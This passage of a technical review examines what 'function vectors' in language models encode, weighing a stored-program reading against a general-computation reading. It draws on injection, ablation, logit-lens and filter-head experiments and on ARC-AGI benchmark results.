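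The proof assumes that a model has learned its training distribution perfectly, and that this distribution is a mixture of hidden Markov models, which generate text by moving at random between hidden states. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on such text. Both transformers and LSTMs, an older design without attention heads like a transformer's, learned in context. Bayesian task selection therefore doesn't require function-vector heads, and evidence for it doesn't show that a model stores the selected task in one vector. Larger models also learned better in context even when they predicted the training text equally well. The theory can't explain this because it depends only on the training data.

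One of the assumptions is that the task in the prompt belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training data. This resembles Chollet's claim that a prompt retrieves something already stored, but it is weaker, because the family can be continuous and so include concepts that never produced a training document. Choosing one of those concepts is hard to distinguish from building a new function out of familiar parts.

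Later work extended the Bayesian account and made it less clearly a theory of lookup. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that transformers imitate a Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from pretraining. It also reports an upper bound on error of log(N)/τ for a mixture of N components and a context of length τ. Going from a thousand components to a million only doubles this bound, so a large number of stored programs need not prevent a short prompt from finding the right one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies a single Bayesian framework to both learning from a prompt and steering a large language model by changing its activations. This brings the theory closer to injection experiments, in which a vector replaces the demonstrations.

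### Demonstrations with random labels

If demonstrations mainly help a model find a task it already knows, mistakes in them should do little harm. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* on six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. They used up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions and normally put 16 demonstrations in the prompt. They replaced each correct label with a random choice from the possible labels, so a cheerful sentence might be labelled "negative".

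Performance generally fell by no more than five percentage points. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. One model, which had received extra training in learning from demonstrations, lost less than a point. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of demonstrations even when every label was wrong.

Other changes lowered scores more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated source lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most of the tests. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the label directly from the input, but made little difference with a reversed method, which scores each label by how well the model can predict the input from it. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible answers and the format.

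This is good evidence for the stored-program reading, at least for these tasks. The inputs and labels indicate that the task is to judge sentiment, and the model has already learned in training to tell which sentences are cheerful. The Bayesian account can also explain the result. If no concept in the family assigns sentiment labels at random, ordinary sentiment classification may still be the best match for the prompt.

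Two findings limit how far the result generalises. On many of the classification datasets, several models did no better than random guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not lower their accuracy much. The pairing of inputs and labels also mattered in some cases, with GPT-J losing nearly ten points on classification when all the labels were wrong.

The effect is much larger on the open-ended tasks in the function-vector experiments. With Todd and colleagues' shuffled demonstrations, GPT-J kept only 39.1% of the correct answers it gave with intact ones. Random labels are fairly harmless only when the rest of the prompt is enough to identify the task. The labels "positive" and "negative" are almost enough by themselves, but a shuffled list of adjectives doesn't show whether the task is to give opposites or synonyms, and Gao and Gao's labels "foo" and "bar" contain no information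 about the task.

### Unfamiliar problems and reasoning models

The 2023 essay does not set a clear limit on what retrieval can achieve, but Chollet later did. In February 2024 he wrote, in a remark the programmer Simon Willison quotes on a weblog, that memorisation works as long as there is no need to adapt to novelty. He expanded on this that December in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), arguing that a model that retrieves and runs stored programs can reach any level of skill at a task, given suitable training data, but cannot pick up a new skill on the fly.

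His evidence was ARC-AGI, a benchmark he created in 2019. Each puzzle typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new grid. Every puzzle follows a different rule. GPT-3 scored 0% and GPT-4o 5%, while brute-force search through simple programs had reached up to 50% years earlier.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet called this a breakthrough and amended his account. He wrote that adapting to novelty takes a stock of reusable programs and the ability to combine them into a new program for the task, and that earlier language models had only the stock. In his view, o3 also searched through possible chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. He considered a chain of thought to be a program, written in ordinary language,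 which the model then carries out. Chollet acknowledged that this was speculation about how o3 worked. OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without that training.

In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (January 2026) credited reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to adapt to new problems, but argued that this ability depended on how well the model's training covered the subject. One piece of evidence came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Given a puzzle as a grid of bare numbers, it called 3 green and 6 magenta. Those are the benchmark's own colours, which the prompt did not mention, so the model had very probably seen similar puzzles in training. The researchers could not measure how much this had helped.

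Results from 2026 contradict a strong version of the stored-program reading, on which language models cannot solve unfamiliar problems. In March, ARC Prize (2026) launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, on which frontier models scored 0.26%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% in one configuration, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It worked out the mechanics of the games, wrote them down as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves.

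AI systems also solved open mathematical problems, whose solutions cannot have been in the training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions a proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by GPT-5.6 Sol. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that the organisers pointed to AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations. The organisers are now preparing a benchmark for what they call the invention gap, tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones.

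These successes took long reasoning and search, so they don't show what a single vector does. In the Astra results, at the "high" reasoning setting, the model scored 99.9% when the system preserved its reasoning between moves, but 54.8% when it could keep only the notes it selected. Much of the ability therefore depends on material that accumulates over many forward passes, whereas a function vector comes from the activations of individual passes. A finished proof doesn't show whether each step retrieved a familiar move, with only the sequence being new, or used a more general mechanism.

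The same caution applies to systems that change their weights while solving a puzzle. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 weights that starts from random values and trains on one puzzle at a time. It had no pretrained programs to retrieve and solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, though through training rather than in-context learning.

The remaining claim is about how a model performs a task within a single forward pass. It no longer implies much about what AI can do overall, because a system that retrieves familiar steps may still arrive at something new by combining them over a long chain of reasoning.

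### Predictions for a single forward pass

If a prompt only retrieves programs, demonstrations should rarely give a model a new function. The model should do well on opposites and capitals but badly on an arbitrary rule, such as a substitution cipher with a made-up alphabet. A vector extracted from cipher prompts should have little effect when injected elsewhere. The "foo" and "bar" experiments are not a strong counterexample, because only the labels may have been new to the models.

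Chollet's version also predicts that moving gradually from the vector for one writing style to the vector for another should produce sensible intermediate styles. The Bayesian version instead averages the predictions of separate concepts. If a model is undecided between giving opposites and translating into French, then given "dark" it should split its probability between "light" and "sombre" rather than produce a hybrid of the two tasks. Finding such a split would count against Chollet's continuous program space but not against Bayesian task selection.

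The stored-program reading also predicts that models should fall back on common tasks when the demonstrations are ambiguous or the rule is unusual, so their mistakes should be correct answers to a more familiar task. For example, a model shown an invented rule for forming plurals might give the ordinary English plural. A model with a general mechanism could make the same mistake after two or three demonstrations, when there is still little evidence for the unusual rule. With more demonstrations, however, that model should eventually learn the rule, whereas a model that can only retrieve stored programs should keep giving the familiar answer or settle on the closest stored program.

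## The general-computation reading: the vector is a reference to a function

The general-computation reading builds on the analogy that Todd and colleagues draw between function vectors and function references in programming. A sorting routine, for example, can take a reference to a comparison function and sort by name or by date depending on which function it receives. Similarly, the antonym vector would select the procedure that the later layers run, but would not contain the steps that lead from "dark" to "light".

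The main evidence offered for this reading is that the vector's effect drops sharply when researchers inject it in the last third of the network. If the vector only pushed the output towards the right words, adding it near the end should work about as well as adding it near the beginning. The drop suggests that the vector's effect depends on non-linear steps in later layers. But it doesn't show whether those layers apply a general procedure or look up the answer, since a lookup also takes layers.

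Simple arithmetic also rules out a cruder explanation. Suppose that the vector worked like a word2vec offset, d, that turns each word into its opposite:

V(hot) + d = V(cold) and V(cold) + d = V(hot)

If adding the same offset d turned "hot" into "cold" and "cold" into "hot", then 2d would equal 0, so d would have to be zero. Todd and colleagues cite antonyms as a task that a simple offset cannot perform. A vector that produces the right antonym in both directions must therefore trigger processing that depends on the input word.

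The procedure can also be broader than the demonstrations. The French translation vector comes from prompts that translate single words. With this vector added, GPT-J completed a sentence about a synonym for "link" with "lien", then translated the sentence itself into French.

### Why it matters whether a rule is separate from its inputs

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that standard neural networks could not be good models of the mind. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) revisits the argument. People who understand "dogs chase cats" also understand "cats chase dogs". A symbolic system has this ability automatically, because "chase" works like a rule with two slots that any noun can fill. A network that had learned each sentence separately might understand one and not the other. A rule with open slots also applies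 to new inputs, so a finite system can handle an unlimited number of sentences.

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* points out that the success of language models at processing symbols in context contradicts decades of critiques claiming that neural networks cannot manipulate abstract symbols. Function vectors bear on this debate because they seem to represent a rule separately from the inputs it applies to.

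It is not obvious how vectors could do this. Adding the vectors for "dogs", "chase" and "cats" gives the same total in any order. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested a solution that pairs each word with its role in the sentence:

representation = W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is the vector for a word, rᵢ is the vector for its role, such as subject or object, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. W and b resize and reshape the result. This formula closely approximated internal representations in all seven language models the researchers examined. When they used it to move "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if its input had described a clever lawyer. The formula also worked for sentences with "scientist"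 as the subject when the researchers fitted it without any such sentences, so the networks don't seem to store a separate entry for each pairing of word and role.

Correct answers alone can't show that a model works this way. Griffiths and colleagues stress that a network that closely approximates a rule gives mostly the same answers as one that contains it. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that one model, OLMo, kept getting 50% of its answers exactly right while its application of the rule collapsed. Researchers therefore have to examine the model's internal steps.

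### Heads that carry a condition for filtering lists

Many programming languages have a filter function, which takes a list and a condition and returns the items that meet the condition. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in Llama-70B. When a prompt gives a list of objects and then asks for the fruit, certain attention heads in the middle layers put most of their attention on the fruit.

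A head gets its attention weights by comparing vectors. For the current token it computes a search vector, q. (The usual name is "query", but it has nothing to do with the query in a prompt.) For each earlier token it computes a key, k, and the weights are

softmax(q · k / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. The better a key matches the search vector, the more attention its token gets. Sen Sharma and colleagues suspected that the search vector holds the condition "is a fruit", and that the keys hold the properties of the items.

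The researchers ran the model on one prompt that asked for a fruit, and on another that asked for a vehicle from a different list, which also contained a fruit. Then they repeated the second run with search vectors from the first. If the model now chose the fruit from the second list, the condition had moved with the vectors. Changing a single head was often too weak because other heads counteracted it, so they trained a mask to select heads that worked together, which picked 79, under 2% of the total.

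With these heads, the model chose the intended item in 86% of cases. The researchers had selected the heads using only kinds of object, but they also carried conditions about people's professions (84%), the country of a landmark (58%) and nationality (50%). They almost never carried rhyme conditions (4%), so they seem to deal with meaning and not sound. Disabling them cut accuracy on the original task from 100% to 22.5%, whereas disabling the same number of random heads left it at 99.6%.

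The search vectors carried a condition, not just an answer. They still worked 80% of the time when the first list contained no fruit. When the researchers moved the search vectors and also swapped the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item in the second list, the model chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. The condition and the properties of the items are therefore in different vectors, which attention brings together. Adding the search vectors for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a condition that either kind of item could meet, with a success rate of 65%.

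The model doesn't always filter like this. When the question comes before the list, success drops to near zero, apparently because the model can check each item as it processes the list and mark the ones that match. When the researchers planted such a mark on an item that neither prompt asked for, the model chose that item. The model also hardly needed the filter heads to count or to check whether an item was present, with accuracy at 90% and 99% without them.

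Filter heads are also different from function-vector heads. When the researchers used 79 function-vector heads instead, the condition transferred in only 0.2% of cases. The study gives strong evidence that a language model can represent a condition separately from the items it applies to, but only indirect support for the claim that function vectors do the same.

### A rule that applies to arbitrary words

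Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that trained task vectors, found a more direct connection in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3 70B puzzles like "lamp fork lamp, river nine river, cloud shoe", where the next word should be "cloud". The third word repeats the first in this pattern, called ABA, and the second in the other pattern, ABB. After two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time. The words were random, so it could not get the answer from associations between them. Psychologists had earlier used such patterns in experiments with seven-month-old infants to argue that people process symbols.

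The researchers describe three stages:

- In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words within each example and represent the third word by its role, A or B.
- In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the earlier examples to predict the role that should come next.
- In late layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished example and promote it as the output.

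Yang and colleagues compare the last stage to dereferencing in programming, where a program follows a pointer to the value stored at that location.

The researchers separated roles from words by using pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp fork lamp" and "fork lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. If patching a head's output from one prompt into the other shifts the model towards the answer under the other rule, that head must carry information about the role. Ablation showed that all three stages were necessary. Disabling the highest-scoring heads of any one stage quickly brought the probability of the correct answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost every head in the model to get the same effect when they started with low-scoring heads from the same layers.

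The symbolic induction heads were largely the same as the function-vector heads. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.13 for ordinary induction heads, which continue repeated sequences of actual tokens. However, Yang and colleagues calculated the function-vector scores on ABA and ABB prompts, so this doesn't show that the heads behind the antonym or capital-city vector work the same way. The heads' outputs also kept some information about the particular words, so the roles are only approximately abstract.

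A correlation also can't show that a function vector does the job of the middle stage. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested whether it does by injecting function vectors into Gemma 2 2B and then disabling one stage at a time. The prompt contained only the first two words of a pattern, with no examples.

| Condition | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
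|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector | 86% | 89% |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads disabled | 65% | 89% |
| Function vector, retrieval heads disabled | 13% | 29% |

The vector can replace the middle stage entirely for ABB and partly for ABA, but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn the vector into a word. This fits Todd and colleagues' comparison well, because the vector specifies the rule and a separate part of the network retrieves the word that fits it. However, Wessel multiplied the vector by 25 before injecting it, so the experiment shows what the retrieval heads can do with a very strong signal, which may differ from what happens in an ordinary run.

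### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

If a model represents an operation separately from its inputs, researchers should be able to move that operation to another set of symbols with the same structure. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (Shan, 2026) tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three sets of 16 symbols: the numbers 0 to 15, the letters a to p, and the four-digit binary strings. The operations were to give the next symbol, the previous symbol, or the mirror image, which swaps the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on.

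For each symbol x, Shan subtracted the model's internal state under one operation from its state under another:

Δ(x) = h(previous, x) − h(next, x)

For the number 3, the two answers are 2 and 4. Shan added this difference to the model's state on a prompt that asked for the letter after "i". If the difference carries the change of operation, the output should move from "j" towards "h". Converting the number's answer into a letter would instead give "c", because "i" is five places further along in its set than 3 is among the numbers.

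Transfer between numbers and letters averaged 0.55, where 1 is a full shift from one operation's answer to the other's. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03. A difference taken from the wrong pair of operations scored 0.29, so only about half of the effect was specific to the right operation.

This was the only one of 36 planned combinations of wording, symbol sets and operations that passed in two rounds. Most of the others were never properly tested because the model didn't do the basic tasks reliably enough. Only 12 qualified in the first round and six in the second. The successful combination covers a single model, two adjacent layers and two very familiar sequences. Shan also calculated a separate difference for each symbol, so the result doesn't show that one vector for "previous" works on every input. It is much weaker evidence than the studies of filter heads and ABA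 patterns.

### A lookup system also needs a pointer

A supporter of the stored-program reading could accept nearly all of these results, because a function vector could equally be the key that retrieves a stored program. Success on new words doesn't rule out retrieval, because "repeat the first item" could be a stored program that accepts any input. Wessel's other results fit this idea. Wessel could already detect the three stages after one example, when Gemma solved only 17% of ABA puzzles, and individual heads' effects grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Wessel concludes that examples supply input to a circuit already in the weights.

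Both readings need a pointer, so the test between them is whether the procedure it points to is general. A pointer to a table of capitals doesn't help with a country missing from the table. The procedure for the ABA pattern works on arbitrary words, and 10,000 words give almost 100 million ordered pairs, so the model is unlikely to store an answer for each. If "stored program" covers procedures this general, the two readings hardly differ on this task.

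The two readings can still differ on whether different tasks share the same machinery. The filter heads are good evidence of sharing, because the same heads handled fruit and professions and only the condition changed. The evidence for function vectors is weaker. Todd and colleagues used the same ten heads in GPT-J for every task and describe a "generic function-invocation mechanism", but those heads only produce the vector. The later layers that respond to it could contain a separate routine for each task. On either reading, the model has to get capitals from stored facts, since nothing about the word "Japan" implies "Tokyo".

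Opiełka and colleagues give another reason for caution. They searched for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format of the question, and summed those outputs to make "concept vectors". In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 50 concept-vector heads and the top 50 function-vector heads shared only one head. They then tried to steer the model towards antonyms in a prompt that mixed antonyms with French translation and ended with "salty". The function vector from English antonym prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts favoured the beginnings of French words, and the one from multiple-choice prompts mostly favoured an opening bracket. Concept vectors raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from, but they had little effect on zero-shot prompts. So the model does have a fairly abstract representation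 of opposites, but that representation is not the main driver of its answers.

Training may determine whether a model learns a general procedure. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns. In some versions each word appeared only as an A or only as a B, so a network could learn which words go with which role and ignore the rule. These networks were nearly perfect on ordinary test prompts, but when the words swapped roles, only those trained on a vocabulary larger than 100 words still succeeded. More varied training data generally favoured the abstract rule, and even a plain network without attention learned it. A large language model could therefore have general procedures for some tasks and little more than learned associations for others.

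### What each reading predicts

The table sets out what each reading predicts on five questions where experiments could tell them apart.

| Question | Stored-program reading | General-computation reading |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vector carry the task or the answers? | It carries enough to identify a familiar task, which may be little more than the kind of answer expected. | It carries the relation between input and output, which a list of likely answers cannot replace. |
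| How does the model build the vector from the examples? | Examples add evidence for a known task, so wrong pairings do little harm if other clues identify it. | Heads extract the relation from each input and its output, so wrong pairings should damage the vector. |
| Does the vector select an old ability or specify a new one? | It works only for tasks close to those learned in training, and unusual rules give way to familiar ones. | It can also specify an invented rule, which the model then applies to new inputs. |
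| Can researchers combine and interpolate vectors? | In Chollet's version, points between two vectors give sensible intermediate programs. In the Bayesian version, the model divides its probability between the answers to the two tasks. | Vectors for parts of a task combine into a vector for the whole, even if the combination is rare in training. |
| How much of a task does a single vector carry? | One vector is enough for a familiar task, however complex, but not for details that appear only in the prompt. | One vector is enough for any rule that the shared machinery can run, so failures depend on the rule's complexity more than its familiarity. |

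## Whether the vector carries the task or the answers

A vector that raised the scores of all capital cities by the same amount could pass an injection test. Given the prompt "Japan →", a language model associates Japan more closely with Tokyo than with Paris or Cairo, so Tokyo will probably score highest once capitals outscore other words. Such a vector would encode only the kind of answer to expect, not the relation between countries and capitals. If function vectors work like this, a successful injection is weak evidence that the model represents a function.

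### Where simple vector arithmetic works

For some tasks, a language model does get from the question to the answer by adding a fixed vector. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the logit lens to follow GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model, as it named the capital of Poland after one worked example. "Poland" was the top word at layers 15 to 18, and "Warsaw" was the top word from layer 19 onwards. The feed-forward network at layer 19 made the switch by adding a vector, o:

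state("Poland") + o = state("Warsaw")

Adding the same o to a state that represented "China" produced "Beijing". To rule out help from the prompt, the researchers used nonsense text that repeated "table mug free China", which leads the model to predict "China" but contains no hint about capitals. They replaced the outputs of the feed-forward networks in the last six layers with o. The correct capital became the top word for 21.3% of countries, and its average rank rose from about tenth to third. Similar vectors put the capitalised form of a word first in 53.5% of cases and the past tense of a verb first in 7.8%. Each vector came from a single ordinary prompt.

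In about 37% of the capital-city cases, o had no real effect. Sometimes the model named the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. One would expect mistakes like this if o mainly adds something like "capital city" and the representation of the country has to determine which capital.

The feed-forward networks matter mainly when the model has to get the answer from what it learned in training. Merullo and colleagues showed this with questions about the colour of an object. The model can copy "brown" from the prompt if the worked example gives "silver", but has to change it to "Brown" if the example gives "Silver". Removing 24 feed-forward networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, cut accuracy by 73 points, to 1%, on the capitalised version, but by only 17 points on the copying version.

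The mechanism also seems to need a one-to-one relation. With countries and their languages, or names and nationalities, the logit lens did not show the model first bringing up the word in the question and then replacing it with the answer. It did show these stages when the model turned adjectives into their "un-" forms, such as "able" into "unable". The results are less clear in other models. In GPT-J, the method worked well for upper-casing but only weakly for capitals and past tenses.

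*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) proposes that word2vec-style arithmetic works only in the part of a model's state that represents meaning. The state for "boat" also holds facts about the word itself, such as its first letter and what it rhymes with.

The offset o is probably not a function vector. Todd and colleagues point out that o works best in late layers and has little effect in early ones, while function vectors show the opposite pattern. Both could still be part of one process, in which a function vector in the middle layers sets the task and a late feed-forward network adds the offset that produces the answer.

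### Why a fixed push cannot produce antonyms

An offset can turn "able" into "unable" because the task runs in only one direction. Opposites run in both, and an offset v that led from "hot" to "cold" and back again would have to be zero. The same argument covers any task that eventually returns to its starting point. If adding v moved each day of the week to the next, seven additions would lead back to the first day:

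x + 7v = x, so v = 0

Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors for "next item" and "previous item" from lists that mixed days, months, letters and numbers. Given only "Sunday", GPT-J repeated "Sunday". With the next-item vector it output "Monday", and with the previous-item vector it output "Saturday". The next-item vector also mapped "December" to "January" and "z" to "a".

This argument assumes that a word has the same representation as a query and as an answer. A model might use different ones, in which case v need not be zero. But a similar argument works on the scores the model gives to next words. Suppose the model tends to repeat the query. After "hot" it gives "hot" a score of 5 and "cold" a score of 3, and after "cold" it does the reverse. A vector that adds a fixed amount to each word's score would have to raise "cold" by more than 2 points relative to "hot" to get the first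 antonym right. But after "cold", the wrong answer "cold" already leads by 2 points, and the same vector would increase that lead.

In general, if s(y|x) is the score of word y after query x, and b(y) is the fixed amount that the vector adds to y, then getting both antonyms right requires:

b(cold) − b(hot) > s(hot|hot) − s(cold|hot)

b(hot) − b(cold) > s(cold|cold) − s(hot|cold)

The left sides add up to zero. If the model would otherwise repeat the query in both cases, the right sides are both positive, so no choice of b can work. The vector's effect must depend on the query, so later layers have to process the vector and the query together.

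The argument fails if the model already ranks the correct antonym above the query but something else keeps it from answering correctly. For example, GPT-J answered "I don't know" when given only the number 21, and a vector that raised the scores of all numbers might fix that. Some of a function vector's success could therefore come from making the model give the right kind of answer, even on a task that no fixed change to the scores could perform in full.

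### Rebuilding a function vector from its words

If a function vector works by promoting certain words, the logit lens should reveal those words, and a new vector that promotes them to the same degree should work just as well. Todd and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-J. The capital-city vector decoded to "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", the past-tense vector to words such as "received" and "changed", and the plural vector to words such as "cards" and "helmets". The antonym vector decoded to "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal rather than list likely answers. The French translation vector decoded mostly to nonsense.

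*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) suggests where decoded words like "Moscow" and "Paris" could come from. In its simplified linear model, half of the internal state represents inputs and half represents outputs. A task vector contains a weighted mixture of the answers in the demonstrations. Since the final layer reads only the output half, decoding the vector gives words of the same kind as those answers. The decoded words might therefore be left over from the demonstrations, whatever the vector does in later layers.

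The second test is more informative because it measures an effect. Todd and colleagues took the probabilities that the original vector gives to its top k words, Q, and searched for a new vector with the same decoded probabilities:

v̂ = the v that minimises CE(Q, D(v))

Here D(v) is the set of probabilities obtained by decoding v, and CE is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the two sets of probabilities match. The match was almost perfect in every case. The researchers then injected the new vectors into zero-shot prompts, with these results:

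| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words | Rebuilt from all 50,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country → capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English → French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

For antonyms, the vector rebuilt from 100 words reached only 4.8% accuracy, about what GPT-J averages on these tasks with no vector. For capitals, the rebuilt vector kept 70% of the original accuracy, so promoting city names seems to account for much of that vector's effect. The comparison somewhat favours capitals, though, because a hundred words can cover a large share of the world's capitals but only a tiny share of all possible antonyms or capitalised words.

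The good results in the last column don't show that words are enough. GPT-J's residual stream has only 4,096 numbers, so a vector that reproduces 50,000 word probabilities can't differ much from the original. Oddly, the capital-city vector still did worse with all the words than with 100. The size of that drop is uncertain, because both scores had standard deviations of 15 to 19 points between runs.

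Todd and colleagues also measured which words become more likely when they inject the original vector. These words depended on the query, whereas a fixed change to word scores would favour the same words for every query. With the query "South Africa", the capital-city vector made the first token of "Pretoria" about 110 times as likely, but "London" less than four times as likely. With "Syria", "Damascus" gained the most. Given "static", the antonym vector mainly promoted "evolving", "flexible" and "dynamic", while the probabilities of the words it decodes to, such as "counterpart" and "lesser", hardly changed.

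These results rule out a fixed list of answers, at least for the queries shown. But the other words that gained most after "South Africa" were the beginnings of Johannesburg, Durban, Cape Town and Kimberley, and after "Syria" they included Raqqa and Aleppo. The capital-city vector may therefore carry something close to "a city", with some preference for the capital, which later layers combine with the country. This explanation is harder to apply to antonyms, because "flexible" and "dynamic" have little in common as answers except that they contrast with "static".

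### Injection without a readable answer

Nadaf looked for cases where injecting the vector works although the logit lens cannot decode the answer. The experiment covered 12 tasks on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. To make each task's vector, Nadaf averaged the model's states over 15 prompts with demonstrations and subtracted the average over 15 zero-shot prompts. The lens test used zero-shot prompts with no injected vector. A task passed a test if its accuracy was above 10%.

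| | Injection succeeds | Injection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens finds the answer | 58 | 3 |
| Logit lens doesn't find the answer | 10 | 1 |

Nadaf expected to find tasks where the lens could decode the answer but injection could not produce it. Only three of the 72 combinations of task and model fit that pattern, while in ten, injection produced answers that the lens could not decode. For capitals on the base Llama model, injection reached 88.0% accuracy, but the right answer was among the lens's top ten words at most 5.6% of the time.

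Nadaf also decoded the vectors themselves. On average, only 0.3 to 3.5% of their top 50 words were correct answers for the task, depending on the model. Even vectors with over 90% accuracy decoded to fragments such as "aber" and "oman". Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode "computational instructions" rather than answers.

This differs from Todd and colleagues' finding that most of their vectors decoded to words of the right kind. Nadaf's vectors are differences between whole states, often from early layers, whereas Todd's are sums of selected heads' outputs. Nadaf's measure is also stricter because it counts only correct answers from a task's own list of 60 to 95 pairs. A plural vector that decoded to "cards" and "helmets" would score zero if neither word was on the list.

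The comparison between injection and the lens has a more serious problem. After the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token. The 5.6% score for capitals comes from layer 32, Llama's last, so it means that without the vector, the model rarely had the capital among its ten most likely next tokens. It is interesting that injection changes this, but it isn't evidence that the vector works through a route the lens doesn't detect.

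The two tests are also scored differently. Injection usually counts as a success if the answer appears anywhere in the next five tokens, while the lens test requires the answer's first token at the next position. A model that writes "the city of Paris" passes the injection test but could fail the lens test. The injection rule is especially lenient when the task is to give a word's first letter, as in three of the ten key cases. If the letter only has to appear somewhere in the output, the model could pass by repeating the word.

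Nadaf also applied the lens during injection. For capitals on the base Llama model, the score still never exceeded 7.8%. If this test included the last layer, as the first one did, the capital usually wasn't among the likely next tokens even when injection succeeded, and the scoring rules could explain most of the gap. On the instruction-tuned Mistral model, injection raised the lens score for the colours of objects from 1.2% to 91.8%. Nadaf suggests that function vectors work by different mechanisms in different model families. The difference could also be because Mistral gives the answer straight away while Llama puts other words first.

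The injection scores are also the best that Nadaf found across all layers and at least eight strengths, from half to five times the vector's length. The lens scores are the best across layers only. Choosing the best strength as well could raise a weak effect above the 10% threshold, though it can't explain scores like 88%.

Better decoders recovered some of the missing answers. The tuned lens, which applies a learned correction to each layer before decoding, closed only one of 14 gaps (the main comparison had fewer gaps). Nadaf then trained a small neural network to predict the answer from the model's state, and a second one on randomly reassigned answers as a control. A result counted only if the first network beat the control by at least five points. By this test, the answer was present in five of the ten key cases.

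Three of the other five cases involve the colours of objects, where the test had little chance of succeeding. There are so few common colours that a network can usually rank the right one in its top ten without using any information about the object. The control scored 88 to 99% on this task, which left almost no room to beat it, so the result doesn't show that the answer was missing from the model's state. The two remaining cases are first letters on the base Llama model and synonyms on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

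### Transfer between prompt templates

Nadaf's other main result is about how well vectors transfer between prompt wordings. Each task had eight templates in four styles, such as "The capital of {X} is" and "capital({X}) =". Nadaf extracted a vector with each template and injected it into prompts that used each of the other seven, for 4,032 pairs across all tasks and models. On the base Llama model, the antonym vectors scored 73.8% on their own template and 74.4% on the others. English-to-Spanish translation lost the most, falling from 83.3% to 65.6%. On all six models, vectors transferred between styles about as well as within a style.

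This is weaker evidence for an abstract task representation than it looks, because all of Nadaf's templates name the task. A prompt such as "What is the capital of Japan?" already calls for a capital, so the vector may only make the model answer directly. Merullo and colleagues saw this effect with GPT-2 Medium. When asked that kind of question with no worked example, the model tended to begin a full sentence, "The capital of Poland is". Injecting o raised the share of immediate correct answers from 5.6% to 33.0%, even though the prompt had specified the task.

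A harder test uses prompts that don't name the task. Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked in 20 other formats of this kind, but GPT-J's average accuracy was 17.5 points lower than in the original format. The format therefore mattered more than in Nadaf's experiment, though this comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and different kinds of vector.

Opiełka and colleagues found a much stronger effect, with vectors extracted from different question formats being nearly orthogonal. Within a single format, the vectors in Llama 3.1 70B had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. A large part of a function vector may therefore encode the form of the answer, such as a French word or the letter of a multiple-choice option.

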